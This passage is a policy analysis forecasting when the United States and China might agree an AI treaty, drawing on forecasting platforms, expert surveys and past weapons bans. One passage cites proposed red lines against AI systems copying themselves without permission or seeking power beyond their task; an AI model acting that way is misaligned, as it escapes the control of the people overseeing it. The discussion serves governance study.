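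However, alarm may lead to talks that still fall well short of what Guest had in mind. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Trump telling reporters in July about the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs from the September summit. The summit's other security result was an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side explained how the November understanding on keeping humans in charge of military AI decisions would work.

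Nothing Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 limits AI training in either country. The absence of such extreme measures doesn't prove that a risk awareness moment has not come, because Guest's definition only requires them to be possible. This makes the concept hard to test while events are under way. Historians may well date the moment to September 2026 if a treaty follows in 2030, but they will probably remember that month as a false start if none does. The evidence so far suggests that policymakers in both countries have real concerns, but that those who decide US policy have probably not had a risk awareness moment.

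Guest thought that alarm in one country might be enough for an agreement, because its government could offer its rival something in return for joining. He considered an agreement much more likely if both governments were worried. He was about 70% confident that a risk awareness moment among American policymakers would lead to one among Chinese policymakers within a year.

He imagined a roughly lognormal distribution for the length of successful talks, with a long tail of slow cases. With his interval of two to eight years, half of the successful talks would finish within four years. The table combines this distribution with his 40% chance of serious talks to turn his estimate into dates.

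| Date of the risk awareness moment | Median signing date if talks succeed | 90% interval | Chance of signature by January 2030 | Chance by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | September 2030 | 2028 to 2034 | 13% | 38% |
| September 2028 | September 2032 | 2030 to 2036 | under 1% | 34% |
| September 2030 | September 2034 | 2032 to 2038 | 0% | 22% |

On Guest's figures, an agreement before 2030 is therefore unlikely even if September 2026 was the moment. A forecaster who sees only a one-in-four chance that it was would put the probability of an agreement by January 2030 at about 3%. The date of the moment matters much less to the probability of an agreement by 2035, which is limited mainly by the 40% chance of serious talks.

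In Guest's forecast, fast AI progress mostly affects when the moment of alarm comes. A striking new ability or a serious accident could bring it forward by years. Guest also allowed for urgency to shorten the talks, but by only about half a year.

### Metaculus on US-China treaties

Two Metaculus questions are easy to confuse. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened in March 2024, is about whether both countries will have joined a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether both will have signed such a treaty. The table shows how the answers changed.

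| Question and date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both party, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both party, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both party, August 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown |
| Both sign, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both sign, August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

All of these forecasts predate the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi, and they come from few people. The question about signing had 19 forecasters in January 2025. By August it had 26, and the question about joining had 22, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page of AI questions. On the same page, 627 people had predicted when AI would be able to write programs that can program AI. Their estimate was April 2028, well before the earliest date in the treaty questions.

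A falling probability can mean that forecasters have become more pessimistic, or only that less time is left. Comparing hazard rates distinguishes the two explanations. If the chance of a treaty within *t* years is *p*, the constant hazard rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*. A forecast of 20% made in October 2024, 5.2 years before January 2030, gives 0.223/5.2, or about 4.3% a year.

| Question and date of forecast | Hazard per year until 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | 2035 to 2040 |
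|---|---|---|---|
| Both party, October 2024 | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Both party, August 2025 | 4% | 2% | not shown |
| Both sign, January 2025 | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Both sign, August 2025 | 7% | 4% | 4% |

The forecasters hardly changed their minds about the chance of both countries joining a treaty before 2030. Their probability fell from 20% to 16% in the ten months to August 2025. If the chance of joining were a steady 4.3% a year, the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 17%. They did become more pessimistic about signing, since the passage of time accounts for only about a third of the fall from 35% to 26%.

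The probability of both countries joining by 2035 dropped from 30% to 25% between July and August 2025. With so few forecasters, two or three people could easily have caused the drop, so it could reflect who happened to answer.

The hazard rates also fall over time, and the August 2025 figures are lower after 2030 than before. The forecasters may expect the next few years to offer the best chance of a treaty. But the rates would also fall if the forecasters were unsure whether the two governments would ever accept one, because each year without a treaty would make it more likely that they never will.

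If the August 2025 rates still held in early December 2026, the chance that both countries would sign before 2030 would be about 19%, and the chance that both would be party to a treaty about 12%. The 12% is close to the 13% that Guest's estimate gives if September 2026 was a risk awareness moment. But the two forecasts are of different events, because Guest's agreement would ban dangerous training runs, while a treaty that only monitored AI development could meet Metaculus's criteria.

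The events of 2026 are a reason to change these rates for some kinds of treaty but not others. The incident channel makes some US-China agreement on AI more likely. But Trump's opposition to international regulation and the new limits on chip exports are reasons not to raise the estimated chance of an agreement that restricts development.

### How the wording changes the answer

A country normally signs a treaty before it becomes a party, so the probability of signing should be higher than the probability of being party, but the size of the gap is harder to explain. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 26% chance of signing by 2030 and a 25% chance of both countries being party by 2035, which suggests that they expected a wait of about five years between the two steps, longer than KEI's mean of 3.4 years. Some may have expected a longer wait because they had in mind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban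 Treaty of 1996, which the United States and China signed but have not ratified.

The earlier figures would imply an even longer wait between signing and joining, about ten years, since the 35% chance of signing by 2030 was close to the 37% chance of joining by 2040. That gap probably reflects differences between two groups of volunteer forecasters more than anyone's view of how long ratification would take.

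In the question about joining, "2030" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. Metaculus closed the 2025 option with a "no" on 1 January 2025, so the 2030 option presumably also refers to the first day of the year. A forecaster who assumed the last day would be allowing an extra year, which adds about three percentage points at the August 2025 rate, almost as much as the community forecast moved in ten months.

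Forecasters give much higher probabilities when a question leaves China out. In late 2025 they gave a 46% chance that at least three G7 countries would join a new international AI safety organisation before 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11*, 2025). That is about 20% a year, nearly three times the rate for a US-China signature. Three friendly governments could set up such a body without accepting any limits on AI.

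A question about a joint statement requires less still, but even that can be hard to settle. Mantic's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue*, a copy of a question from the prediction market Manifold, covers official talks between the two governments. Separate documents count as a joint statement if they are identical or nearly so, refer to a common agreement, appear within 24 hours of each other and have been endorsed by senior officials. The two governments published their accounts of the September summit on the same day but gave the dialogue different names, so judges could disagree about whether the texts are nearly identical.

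The same problem could arise with the incident channel. Suppose the two governments signed a memorandum in 2027, binding under international law, that required each to report serious AI accidents. Whoever resolves the Metaculus question would still have to decide whether the memorandum was a "treaty" and whether reporting accidents counts as monitoring AI development. A forecaster who expects such a memorandum could reasonably give a high or a low probability, depending on how they interpret those terms.

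### Forecasts from expert panels

*AI and the Next Global Order*, a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a much more exact question: how likely was it that a multilateral treaty with binding obligations on frontier AI and verification beyond voluntary reporting would be in force by 2035? A treaty between only the United States and China would not count, nor would one that relied on members' self-reporting. Respondents answered on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so their answers can't be converted into hazard rates.

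The survey also asked respondents to score how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, with 100 meaning that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a median score of 29, with more than 80% of respondents giving a score below 50. The experts most often chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the most likely driver of a binding framework, if one emerged by 2035. However, Brandt and Segal's summary of the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, calls such an agreement "a dim prospect".

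More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent if it happened. They rated the effect of each of several events separately, and many thought the same of a binding treaty. The summary also states that more than 70% considered an accident the most likely trigger for change, which goes further than the survey question.

The survey closed in mid-June 2026, before the Washington summit, with 362 responses. Among respondents who described themselves, 84% were based in North America, 3% were based in East Asia and the Pacific, and 41% were 65 or older. About three-quarters rated their knowledge of international relations as strong, but only 39% said the same of AI. The results are therefore a better guide to what American foreign policy experts expected than to what the Chinese government might accept.

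In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. The survey included no question about treaties, but the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers national regulation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That implies a 15–20% chance each year, about four times the annual chance Metaculus forecasters gave of the United States and China joining a treaty.

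On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Under the survey's wording, this did not count as restricting their release because the models were already public, though many readers would call it a restriction on safety grounds.

The panel's forecasts of accidents can be used to check the treaty forecasts. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes more politically damaging than cooperating. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2035, which makes the chance of one by then about 31%. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures gives 35%.

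If a treaty needed a crisis of this size, the 25% chance on Metaculus that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2035 would look too high. For that forecast to be right, 70–80% of such crises would have to produce a treaty that both countries had joined by that year, but only one of the three best-known nuclear accidents quickly led to a binding agreement. The 40% chance of signing by 2035 would be impossible, because it is higher than the chance of the crisis itself. Either the Metaculus forecasters expected governments to act on warnings or smaller incidents, or they were too optimistic. This comparison is rough because the forecasts came from different groups.

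In an earlier exercise in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 professional forecasters and specialists for two days. The group was also pessimistic about an international AI treaty, but on less evidence. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers said the results had low to moderate resilience, meaning that they might change with more thought.

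One workshop scenario shows what the participants thought a treaty might need. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, some of whom resign or kill themselves. The United States then leads talks on a ban on training runs above about 10^28 operations. China resists at first, but joins because membership gives it access to AI chips. China is also at least five years behind in AI in this scenario, which would give the United States far more leverage than it would have over a close competitor.

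None of the questions above covers a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the subject would suit a forecasting platform well. The CCW group must report in 2028, and it would be easy to judge whether members had adopted a protocol by the end of that year. The chance of that should be lower than the 12.5% that Laplace's rule gave for just a negotiating mandate by then.

### What analysts expect from the US-China talks

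Policy analysts seldom give probabilities, but most who wrote before the September summit expected little from it. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. The summit's results fit both predictions, but this is only modest evidence of forecasting skill because summits almost never produce major treaties.

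Analysts disagree more about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to lead to some limits on AI development in China and modest ones in the United States. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replied in July that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk as if it were an arms control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo made a more modest suggestion, that the two governments define red lines for matters such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of AI models, but the paper considered even this too ambitious for the next stage. The incident channel announced in September falls short of Triolo's proposal.

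Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives one of the few explicit timetables. It forecasts that the process will take at least one to two years and lead to something other than a single arms control treaty. Part of the delay comes from within the Chinese and US governments. Many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The US government began building a classified evaluation process under an executive order of June 2026, but that process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies want to lead it.

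This cause of delay differs from the one in Fearon's model. Even if two governments both wanted a compute threshold immediately, they would still need officials who could measure a model's danger and commit their government to the result. This work could start before any negotiating mandate, and some of it would be useful even without a treaty. Starting early would make Guest's four years go more smoothly, since he assumed that governments could work out verification while they negotiated.

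### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A forecast for 2035 or 2040 can't be checked soon, so its credibility depends partly on how well people have predicted similar things. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined geopolitical forecasts that experts and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that seldom change, such as borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Experts beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise did not help.

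Specialists' advantage on the nuclear questions may not extend to forecasting a US-China AI treaty. In both cases only a few governments matter, and specialists can follow those governments' interests, technical abilities and past promises. But specialists in nuclear proliferation had decades of cases to learn from by 1988, whereas no two countries have yet signed a treaty limiting frontier AI.

The 1988 and 1997 forecasts also concerned subjects that changed slowly, while AI changes quickly. The published figures are safest to use over short periods. Guest's method and the Metaculus rates both give less than one chance in five of a treaty by 2030, even when Guest's method counts from September 2026. The 50% on Metaculus for 2040 comes from only 26 people and mostly reflects how little they know.

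## Whether campaigns can bring a treaty sooner

Guest's four-year forecast assumed that advocates would push hard for an agreement. People who think such pressure works usually point to the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Each treaty was ready to sign less than two years after a group of governments committed to a ban. None of the three included the countries that held most of the weapons it banned.

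### How governments concluded the three bans

Six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They first put their case to members of the CCW, who tightened the rules on mines in May 1996 but did not ban them. That October, Canada held a conference of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to come back and sign one in December 1997, although nobody had yet negotiated a text.

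Austria wrote a draft, and governments worked on it at several meetings before a final conference in Oslo in September 1997. There the US government asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments could refuse because the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, and they did. In Ottawa that December, 122 states signed the treaty, fourteen months after Axworthy's challenge.

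Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. After CCW members failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban, Norway called its own conference in February 2007, where 46 of the 49 governments present agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to hold a negotiating conference, and 122 states adopted the treaty text there in July 2017.

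| Ban | Main campaign founded | Governments commit to a ban or to talks | Open for signature | Months between the two | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | October 1992 | October 1996 | December 1997 | 14 | March 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | November 2003 | February 2007 | December 2008 | 21 | August 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons | April 2007 | December 2016 | September 2017 | 9 | January 2021 |

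Each time, governments avoided a forum with a consensus rule, set a timetable before they had a text and went ahead with whoever was willing. This shifts the pressure to make concessions from a treaty's supporters to the states that object to it. At the CCW conference in November 2026, which required consensus, supporters of a treaty weakened their wording to keep Russia's consent. In Oslo in 1997, the United States had to accept the majority's text or stay out.

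The short times in the table also depend on when the count starts. The landmine and cluster munitions bans each took about five years from the founding of their campaigns, and the nuclear ban took more than ten. Axworthy could set such a tight deadline partly because campaigners had already spent four years collecting evidence and winning over governments.

### Which countries stayed outside

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined none of the three treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The landmine ban has the most members. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 states bound by it and 31 outside, but also reported extensive use of mines by two non-members, Myanmar and Russia.

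Some members have since decided that keeping the ban is too risky while a hostile neighbour stays out. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ukraine itself is trying to suspend the treaty during the war, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful.

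Armenia gave a similar reason for never joining. At the 1997 signing conference, its government supported the ban but said it would join only if its neighbours were willing to reciprocate, according to a statement reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

A ban among willing states can still influence states that don't join, for instance by making a weapon harder to sell or to defend in public. This matters for autonomous weapons, which many countries might buy or build. Such a ban is much less useful for limiting frontier AI, because the limits would need both the United States and China to take part.

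Taking a text to a vote doesn't solve that problem either. In August 1996 India blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by a huge majority. But the treaty can't enter into force until India, among other states, ratifies it, and India still hasn't even signed it.

### What researchers can establish about cause

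*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the landmine ban by the political scientist Richard Price, makes the best-known case that campaigners mattered. Price traced how they publicised injuries to civilians, compared mines with weapons that states had already outlawed, and put the burden on governments to justify keeping mines. This is good evidence that campaigners changed what governments argued about, but weaker evidence on how much sooner they brought the treaty, because other conditions were also favourable. The Cold War had ended, many governments hardly needed mines, and in 1996 the Red Cross published a study by military experts who doubted that mines were worth much in battle.

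Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) compared campaigns and distinguished several kinds of influence, such as getting an issue onto the agenda, changing what governments say, and changing what they do. It found that campaigns did best when the harm was bodily, the victims were vulnerable, and the chain of responsibility was short and clear. Landmines fit that description almost perfectly, but a future loss of control over AI doesn't, since it hasn't happened and experts disagree about how it would. Injuries to children from chatbots fit much better, so public pressure could easily produce rules on chatbots well before it produced a cap on training.

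Both books mostly cover causes that became campaigns. Charli Carpenter studied causes that did not in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), and found that their fate depended heavily on a few large organisations. If those organisations declined to take up an issue, others tended to ignore it too, however serious the harm. In one of her cases, autonomous weapons, a small group of specialists had been calling for controls since 2009, but the issue attracted wide attention only after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012.

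Counting only successful campaigns therefore underestimates the wait for a treaty, just as counting only signed treaties does. The three campaigns in the table took a mean of 6.9 years to reach signature. The coalition against depleted uranium weapons, founded in 2003, has gone about 23 years without a treaty, and the one against autonomous weapons, launched in 2013, has gone about 13.6 years. Including these two gives three treaties in about 57 years of campaigning, a hazard rate of roughly 5% a year and an expected wait of 19 years.

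Five hand-picked campaigns can't give a reliable rate, and the calculation doesn't show what campaigning adds. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare these weapons with similar ones that nobody campaigned against. States agreed on the two Chernobyl conventions in five months with no comparable campaign, so a campaign isn't always necessary. Simonelli's statistics don't settle whether campaigns bring treaties sooner either.

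### The campaign against killer robots

The coalition now called Stop Killer Robots started its public campaign in April 2013. By that November, CCW members had agreed to hold their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the campaign had helped put the issue on the agenda. More than thirteen years after it started, the campaign has changed what many governments say, but the main opponents of a treaty still reject binding rules.

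After the November 2026 conference again put off the decision on a treaty, several campaigners gave up on the CCW. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged dissatisfied states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states wanting rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.

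They would have many potential partners. The 98 governments counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* are about twice the number that launched the cluster munitions process. Some of the 98 might not follow, since a government can support a treaty inside the CCW partly because it expects the military powers to be members too. The group would also need a country to act as host and set a date, as Canada and Norway did. Several of the seven states that proposed a one-year mandate have relevant experience. Austria, for example, drafted the landmine treaty, and Ireland hosted the final talks on cluster munitions.

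If a host called a conference in January 2027 and the talks took as long as the landmine or cluster munitions process, states could sign a treaty between March and October 2028. The CCW group is due to report that same year. Negotiating outside the CCW might therefore produce a binding agreement by the time the group makes its recommendation, though almost certainly without the United States or Russia. Forecasters who put a low probability on a CCW protocol should keep a separate, higher estimate for a treaty of this kind.

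### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

A newer campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, covers AI in general. Its organisers launched it on 22 September 2025, during the annual session of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the start, and those totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

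The list also includes signatories from the companies and countries that an agreement would have to restrain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, both signed. So did several leading Chinese scientists, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Z.ai. But no governments signed, and most of the national leaders on the list have left office.

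The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are uses or behaviours that nobody may permit. The signatories did not endorse any particular line. The organisers offer examples, such as giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons or letting it pose as a human, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Leaving the lines open made it easier to collect signatures from people who fear different things, but it left governments with most of the work of deciding what to prohibit.

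It is also unclear whether the agreement was meant to be binding. Enforcement suggests a treaty, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the goal as a "political agreement". The essay also mentions a framework convention as one possible form.

That essay explains why the definitions are hard. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission is fairly easy to test because copying is an identifiable act, but a ban on "power-seeking" is harder to test because a system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless task might count. The essay proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly forbidden, then narrowing the grey area case by case. Developers would have to show before release that a system would not cross the line, much as nuclear plant operators have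 to show that their plants are safe. The essay concedes that developers probably could not do this for many current language models, so a government that signed such a rule today might in effect be banning its own companies' products.

The call's deadline gave governments fifteen months, compared with the fourteen Canada allowed for a landmine treaty. But Canada started with fifty governments already taking part and a one-word demand. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the call has produced nothing that meets its terms.

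| What the signatories wanted | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international agreement on red lines | Appeals and declarations, but no agreement |
| Clear prohibitions | Bans on some uses of AI in national and EU law, and a US-China understanding about military decisions with no published details |
| Verification | Calls for independent testing, and no international inspectors |
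| Enforcement | National and EU authorities only |

Some officials have taken up parts of the demand. In September, Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted common safety limits with independent verification. On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). At Bridgetown in November, Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reported.

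The campaign probably didn't cause all of this. The dates match mainly because both groups timed their announcements for the General Assembly. AI models also improved a great deal in the intervening year, which would have worried governments anyway. But the leaders asked for testing and oversight in language close to the campaign's, so the campaign may have influenced what they said once they were worried.

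### Elections and the US position

The Future of Life Institute responded to the US midterm elections of November 2026 by saying that "the pro-human movement is winning". The institute is an interested party, and the election results alone can't show how many people voted with AI in mind.

Even a strong electoral signal would affect a treaty only indirectly, because the new Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but the president decides whether to negotiate with other countries. On 22 September, the day the 21 leaders' appeal appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

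Voters could therefore bring about American rules on AI some years before an international agreement. Such rules would make a later agreement easier to accept. If American developers already had to let the government test their largest models, an American promise to China to continue the tests would add little to the developers' obligations.

### Pressure, incentives and preparation

Supporters of an AI treaty disagree about what would bring one closer. Some argue that governments need a shared goal more than a finished draft. Once governments agree that nobody should build dangerously powerful AI, negotiators can settle which chips to track or where to set a threshold, and trade talks usually start from a similarly general aim. These supporters think it is too early to call an agreement impossible, because nobody yet knows what China or the United States would accept in return for concessions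 elsewhere. They see the campaigner's job as creating enough public pressure for talks to begin.

The Pandemic Agreement gives this argument some support, because governments started with many different aims and ended with weak commitments. The early history of nuclear weapons counts against it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish them, but the American plan began with international control and inspection, while the Soviet plan began with the ban. The two governments shared a goal but never resolved this difference, because neither trusted the other to go first.

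In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that pressure or clever design can produce a preventive agreement. His main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. He argues that the naval arms race continued for years after the First World War despite its cost, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He thinks there is no such shift in incentives for AI, because the United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, the two leading AI powers would have to expose secrets to inspectors, and smaller countries have nothing to bargain with.

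Leicht also expects early agreements to break down as governments learn more about AI. Officials might negotiate over deepfakes or copyright, and heads of government might then reopen the talks when they realize that AI matters for national security. He cites the EU AI Act, which almost failed once AI became a major political issue. But the act's original bans on particular uses survived, which suggests that narrow early agreements may last even if broad ones don't.

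He predicted that the United States would be interested only in bilateral deals, which fits the September summit well. He also thought a sudden awakening was becoming less likely, which looks wrong after the alarm of autumn 2026.

The 1922 treaty is less clear-cut than he suggests. In December 1920 an American senator, William Borah, called on the United States, Britain and Japan to halve their naval building. Peace groups and newspapers took up the idea, and both houses of Congress voted overwhelmingly for a conference on it. The cost of the race gave governments a reason to stop, but public pressure helped decide when they met. The American delegation also came prepared. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, opened the conference in November 1921 by naming the ships each navy should scrap, and the governments signed less than three months later.

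Chatham House (2026) shares Leicht's view that lasting rules usually follow a failure. Its examples include the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new international banking rules, and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. It argues that crises weaken vetoes and make leaders decide faster, but its examples are mostly crises after which governments did act. Greminger replies to the sceptics that states have recently agreed treaties on cybercrime and the oceans despite worsening relations. Neither treaty requires rivals to hold back a technology they are racing to develop, so his examples show only that states still make treaties.

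A middle position is that governments and researchers should prepare now for an opportunity whose timing they can't control. Leicht partly holds this view himself. He wants proposals ready "in the drawer", short enough for leaders to adopt in a late-night crisis meeting and divided into parts that they could accept separately. He criticises most existing drafts for assuming a long, calm period of institution-building. That criticism applies to the draft by Scher and colleagues as a whole, but some of its parts, such as the procedure for registering chips, could be useful on their own.

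Verification benefits most from an early start because nobody can improvise it in a crisis. In 1976 governments at the Geneva disarmament talks set up a group of scientists to work out how a network of seismic stations could detect underground nuclear tests. The group worked for almost two decades and held its first large international trial in 1984. When talks on a comprehensive test ban began in 1994, negotiators could design the monitoring system around the group's results, and they finished in under three years. For AI, the Bristol study's estimates imply that good preparation would cut three to eleven months from the time needed to set up inspections.

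A simple model shows why saving even a little time could matter. Suppose political attention lasts *L* years on average, with a constant chance of fading each year, and talks take *T* years. The chance that they finish before attention fades is e^(−*T*/*L*).

| Length of talks | Attention lasts 2 years on average | Attention lasts 3 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 14% | 26% |
| 3 years | 22% | 37% |

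The numbers are invented, apart from the four years, which is Guest's estimate. Pressure and preparation seem to work better together, since campaigners can keep governments interested for longer and researchers can reduce the time governments need. The model assumes that the United States and China would both negotiate seriously while the attention lasted. Neither a public campaign nor drafts prepared in advance can guarantee that.
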